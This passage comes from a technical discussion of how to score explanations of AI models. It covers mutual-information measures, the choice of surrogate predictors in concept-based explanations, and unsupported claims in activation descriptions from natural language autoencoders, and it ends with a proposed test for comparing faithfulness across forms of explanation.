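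Zhu and Rudzicz tested their scores on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Whether rationales or free text scored higher on informativeness seems to depend on the embedding. Rationales scored higher with an embedding from OpenAI (0.003 against −0.002), and free text scored higher with RoBERTa (0.032 against 0.011). The paper's discussion describes the embeddings differently from its table, so the direction of these differences is uncertain.

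All four values are also very small compared with the 1.10 nats of information in three equally common labels. ChatGPT wrote the free texts from a prompt that included the correct label, so a competent reader could probably recover much more of that information from them. Both the human-marked rationales and ChatGPT's texts justified the correct label rather than a model's prediction, so a high score would show only that an explanation fits the correct label.

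Mutual information also does not depend on what words mean. Swapping "high" and "low" throughout a set of correct explanations would make many of the sentences false, but the exact mutual information would not change, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains information about the output, but not that its claims are true.

### The rule that turns an explanation into a prediction

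The people, language models and trained predictors in these tests all act as surrogates, since they turn an explanation into a predicted output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. Kumar and Ahuja found in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that, for image models, the choice of surrogate can change the result even within a single form of explanation.

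In the explanations they studied, a concept is a direction in the network's last internal representation, and each concept has an importance for each class. They compared three surrogates:

- The surrogate from ICE, a concept method, uses the concepts to rebuild the internal representation and then runs the network's own last layer.
- The surrogate from ConceptSHAP, another concept method, does the same with the help of a small trained network.
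- Their own surrogate, SURF, multiplies how strongly each concept is present by its importance and adds up the results.

The surrogates were tested on explanations whose order of faithfulness was known. The perfect explanation copies the weights of the network's last layer. The next has the same concepts but random importances, and the last has both random concepts and random importances. The table shows how often each surrogate predicted the same class as the network.

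| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The ICE surrogate does not use the importances, so it cannot detect that they are random. The ConceptSHAP surrogate did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones, which suggests that its million trained parameters did the classifying. With a different training objective, it scored about 6% on all three explanations. Language models fail in a similar way when they predict a classifier's output without using the explanation.

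SURF's 97.5% also looks too high for an explanation with random importances. The percentage measures only agreement on the most likely class and misses errors in the probabilities, so Kumar and Ahuja also measure the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities of all classes, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With SURF, this gap is 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.86 with random importances and 0.88 with everything random.

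The two measures also rank real concept methods differently. On the same image task, four of seven methods matched the network's top class for about 99% of images, but their probability gaps ranged from 0.20 for sparse autoencoders to 0.63 for ICE.

Kumar and Ahuja prefer a simple surrogate because they think it should reflect how a person reasons when reading the explanation. This is convincing for the last layer, which only adds up weighted inputs, but they acknowledge that SURF does not work for earlier layers. Other forms of explanation need different surrogates. A surrogate that adds up scores suits attributions, but a counterfactual describes a single case, so its surrogate needs a rule for extending it to others. Prose needs a reader who understands language, and such a reader usually already knows a lot about the task. A score that uses a different surrogate for each form therefore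 compares the surrogates as well as the explanations.

### Useful explanations with unsupported claims

A single score is easier to defend if the qualities it combines rise and fall together. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in written descriptions of a language model's internal activity. The descriptions come from a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes the activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from those words. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

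Lek and colleagues used a language model as a judge and scored three qualities separately:

- For utility, the judge reads only the description and answers questions about the original text, how it continues, and whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
- For source support, the judge compares the description with the original text and counts claims that the text contradicts or does not support.
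- For writing quality, the judge counts passages that are unclear, inconsistent or repetitive.

Descriptions scored high on utility even when the source text did not support most of their claims. With descriptions from four autoencoders released by Anthropic, the judge picked the right continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time, but 76% to 93% of the claims lacked support in the text. In an example from another autoencoder, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offered several other names, which were wrong, but a reader could still learn from it that the text was about to give someone's real name.

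Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders for three models. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The researchers then changed the reward to depend on the whole range of activity compatible with a description, instead of on one reconstruction.

| Model and reward | Questions about the text answered correctly | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
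|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, standard reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3, new reward | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5, standard reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen 2.5, new reward | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |

The two rewards score nearly the same on these questions, even though the new one reduced unsupported claims by 12 to 17 percentage points. A combined score would have to specify how much utility can offset an unsupported claim, and that depends on the reader. A developer looking for something to investigate may accept a description that is often wrong in its details, but an applicant who receives a loan notice should not have to.

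However, a description can be faithful to a model even if the source text doesn't support it, such as when a model given a text about a singer internally represents the wrong name and the description reports that name. Lek and colleagues therefore present source support as a check against the text, not against the model's computation.

Hossain and colleagues also keep their scores separate. Besides contrastiveness, they measure the share of an explanation's visual claims that the image supports and the share of relevant concepts that the explanation mentions. For a question about a dog, an accurate description of the sky would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. They let users explore disagreements between the scores instead of producing one ranking. In a study, 16 AI researchers and practitioners found more potential problems this way than with a spreadsheet.

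### Testing a common scale

Run time and repeatability can already be compared across all forms of explanation. One can also compare how much explanations help a particular reader with a particular task, provided that the result specifies the reader, the test cases, and the wording and length of the explanations. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a quoted sentence helped GPT-5-mini more than the model's own justification did, for questions about Wikipedia passages. This does not show that attributions are more faithful than written explanations. Comparing their faithfulness has no clear meaning unless both make a claim about the same behaviour, such as what the model would do if the applicant found a guarantor.

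Researchers could test a proposed common scale on two models that usually agree but for different reasons. Suppose nearly all applicants with a sufficient salary also have a guarantor. Model A decides by salary alone and model B by guarantor alone, so they agree in almost every case. For one case where they agree, the researchers would write a correct explanation of each model in every form, keeping the content and length as similar as possible. Each predictor would then use one of these explanations to predict model A's decisions about applicants who have a sufficient salary or a guarantor but not both.

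specific gain = accuracy with A's explanation − accuracy with B's explanation

General knowledge about lending should not produce a specific gain, because it is available with either explanation. An explanation that only states the decision would not produce one either, because both models made the same decision. Lek and colleagues use a similar control when they compare descriptions of near-identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They point out that the gap can grow either because the right description helps more or because the wrong one misleads more, so researchers should also report accuracy with no explanation.

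The next step would be to damage explanations of every form in the same way, much as Oikarinen and colleagues did with descriptions of neurons. Researchers could leave out a reason, add an irrelevant one or reverse the direction of an effect. If the scale measures faithfulness, correct explanations with the same content should score about the same in every form, and each damaged version should score lower. If a false sentence scored higher than a correct attribution, the scores would depend on the form. The results should also hold for more than one kind of predictor, including people.

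This test works for rules simple enough to state in every form. A trained network may behave in ways that an attribution can summarise but a short sentence cannot, or the other way round. Researchers could not then give the explanations the same content, so a difference in score might reflect what each form can express.
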